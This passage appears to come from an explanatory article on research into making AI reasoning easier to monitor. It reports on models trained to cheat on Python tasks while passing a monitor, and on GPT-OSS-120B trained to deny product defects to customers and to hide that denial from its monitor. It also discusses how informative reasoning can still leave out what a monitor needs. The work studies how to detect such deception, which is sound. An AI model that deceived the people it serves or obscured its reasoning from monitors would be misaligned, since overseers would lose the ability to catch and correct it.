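Anwar and colleagues started with a Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned to cheat on Python problems while passing a monitor. In a separate experiment, they trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on invented documents until it denied known product defects to customers. They then trained it on documents describing a monitor that checked for this concealment. The model's reasoning became less revealing, although they had not based any reward on that reasoning.

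The table shows results after training for mutual information, with and without the limit on drift. "Good answers" are programs that solved the problem or replies that disclosed the defect. For product defects, the denial and disclosure rates cover only cases where a defect existed.

| Model | Cheats or denials | Good answers | Share caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, before | 86% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
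| Coding, with limit | 27% | 49% | 37% | 4% |
| Coding, without limit | 11% | 21% | 55% | 20% |
| Product defects, before | 56% | 17% | 40% | 9% |
| Product defects, with limit | 25% | 75% | 93% | 1% |
| Product defects, without limit | 0% | 100% | None to catch | 0% |

With the limit, the number of undetected cheats per 100 attempts on the coding task fell from 85 to about 17, mostly because the model cheated less. The training restored only part of the lost evidence. The monitor caught just over a third of the remaining cheats, whereas in the team's earlier coding experiment it had caught at least 92% of cheats by a model that had never trained against it.

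Removing the limit clearly made results worse on this task. The share of attempts that neither cheated nor solved the problem rose from 25% to about 69%, and the share of the monitor's flags that were correct fell from 77% to 23%.

To find out why the model with the limit solved more problems, the team gave its reasoning to the original cheating model, which then wrote the program. The cheating model solved 48% of the problems this way, up from 12% with its own reasoning. It could evidently still write honest solutions when given the other model's reasoning. A model without that ability might have responded differently, for instance by continuing to cheat and stating its plan openly.

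The product-defect result is stronger evidence of better monitoring. Among scenarios that produced denials both before and after training, the catch rate rose from 39% to 93%, so the change in which scenarios led to denials doesn't explain the rise. The behaviour itself was less stable, with denials falling to 14% by step 500 but back at 25% by step 700, and large differences between runs. The model had denied fewer than 1% of defects before it read any of the invented documents.

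In a third experiment, the team damaged GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning by rewarding shorter responses. A language-model judge scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage, following *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything needed to reach the output. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the combined score fell from 3.794 to 3.480. The team reported that training for mutual information recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

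These percentages need checking. Another comparison in the paper lists a GPQA-Diamond score of 3.465 after recovery, which is lower than the score before recovery. If the training helped, the two figures can't be on the same scale.

Shortening the reasoning had also lowered accuracy on AIME from 78% to 59%. Training for mutual information raised it to 64%, so at least in this experiment, restoring informative reasoning didn't lower accuracy further.

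### Results on undamaged models

Anwar and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 whose reasoning they hadn't deliberately damaged. They then had two language-model monitors read part of the model's reasoning and predict whether its answer to a harmful request would be safe. The table gives the better monitor's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers. Chance is 50%.

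| Benchmark | Unsafe answers, before and after | Monitor's balanced accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 26%, 19% | 64%, 75% |
| StrongREJECT | 31%, 22% | 68%, 73% |
| SORRY-Bench | 22%, 23% | 65%, 70% |

The SORRY-Bench result is useful because predictions improved while the rate of unsafe answers hardly changed. A detector that read the model's internal activations also improved on all three benchmarks, so the information became easier to find in the activations as well as in the text.

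When the team trained the undamaged GPT-OSS-120B, its accuracy stayed within a percentage point on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and rose by up to three points on AIME. But its reasoning became longer, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run. With the looser of two drift limits, reasoning on GPQA-Diamond grew from 71 sentences to 115.

Longer reasoning didn't always affect the answer more. On a test of ethical judgements, the team measured whether any passage in a reasoning text clearly changed the probability of the model's eventual answer. After training, a smaller version of GPT-OSS wrote reasoning texts that were roughly twice as long. The share in which the method found such a passage rose from 15% to 18%, or from 24% to 32% when the prompt nudged the model towards one answer. The first increase could easily be due to chance.

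### Information that a monitor can't use

Reasoning can become more informative without revealing what a monitor needs to know. Let Y be whether the output cheats. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues split the total information into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The first part is about cheating and the second is about everything else in the output, so a model could increase its reward by describing its program's layout in greater detail while leaving out that the program cheats. Anwar and colleagues also note that a monitor may fail to extract information in the text, or may misjudge it. The reward can't correct for either problem, because it measures what the reasoning conveys using the model's own probabilities.

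The monitor also influenced this work somewhat, even though it wasn't part of the reward. In the coding experiment, Anwar and colleagues chose the main drift limit by comparing the monitor's catch rates and false alarms during training. They did this before testing on new problems, and the monitor's influence here is far weaker than a reward's. A developer who repeated such choices over many models would need a fresh monitor to check the result.

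The team left it to future work to test whether the gains survive further training or new pressure to pass a monitor. A developer would probably want to train for mutual information near the end, after most of the training that rewards outputs, but any later update could start to undo the gains.
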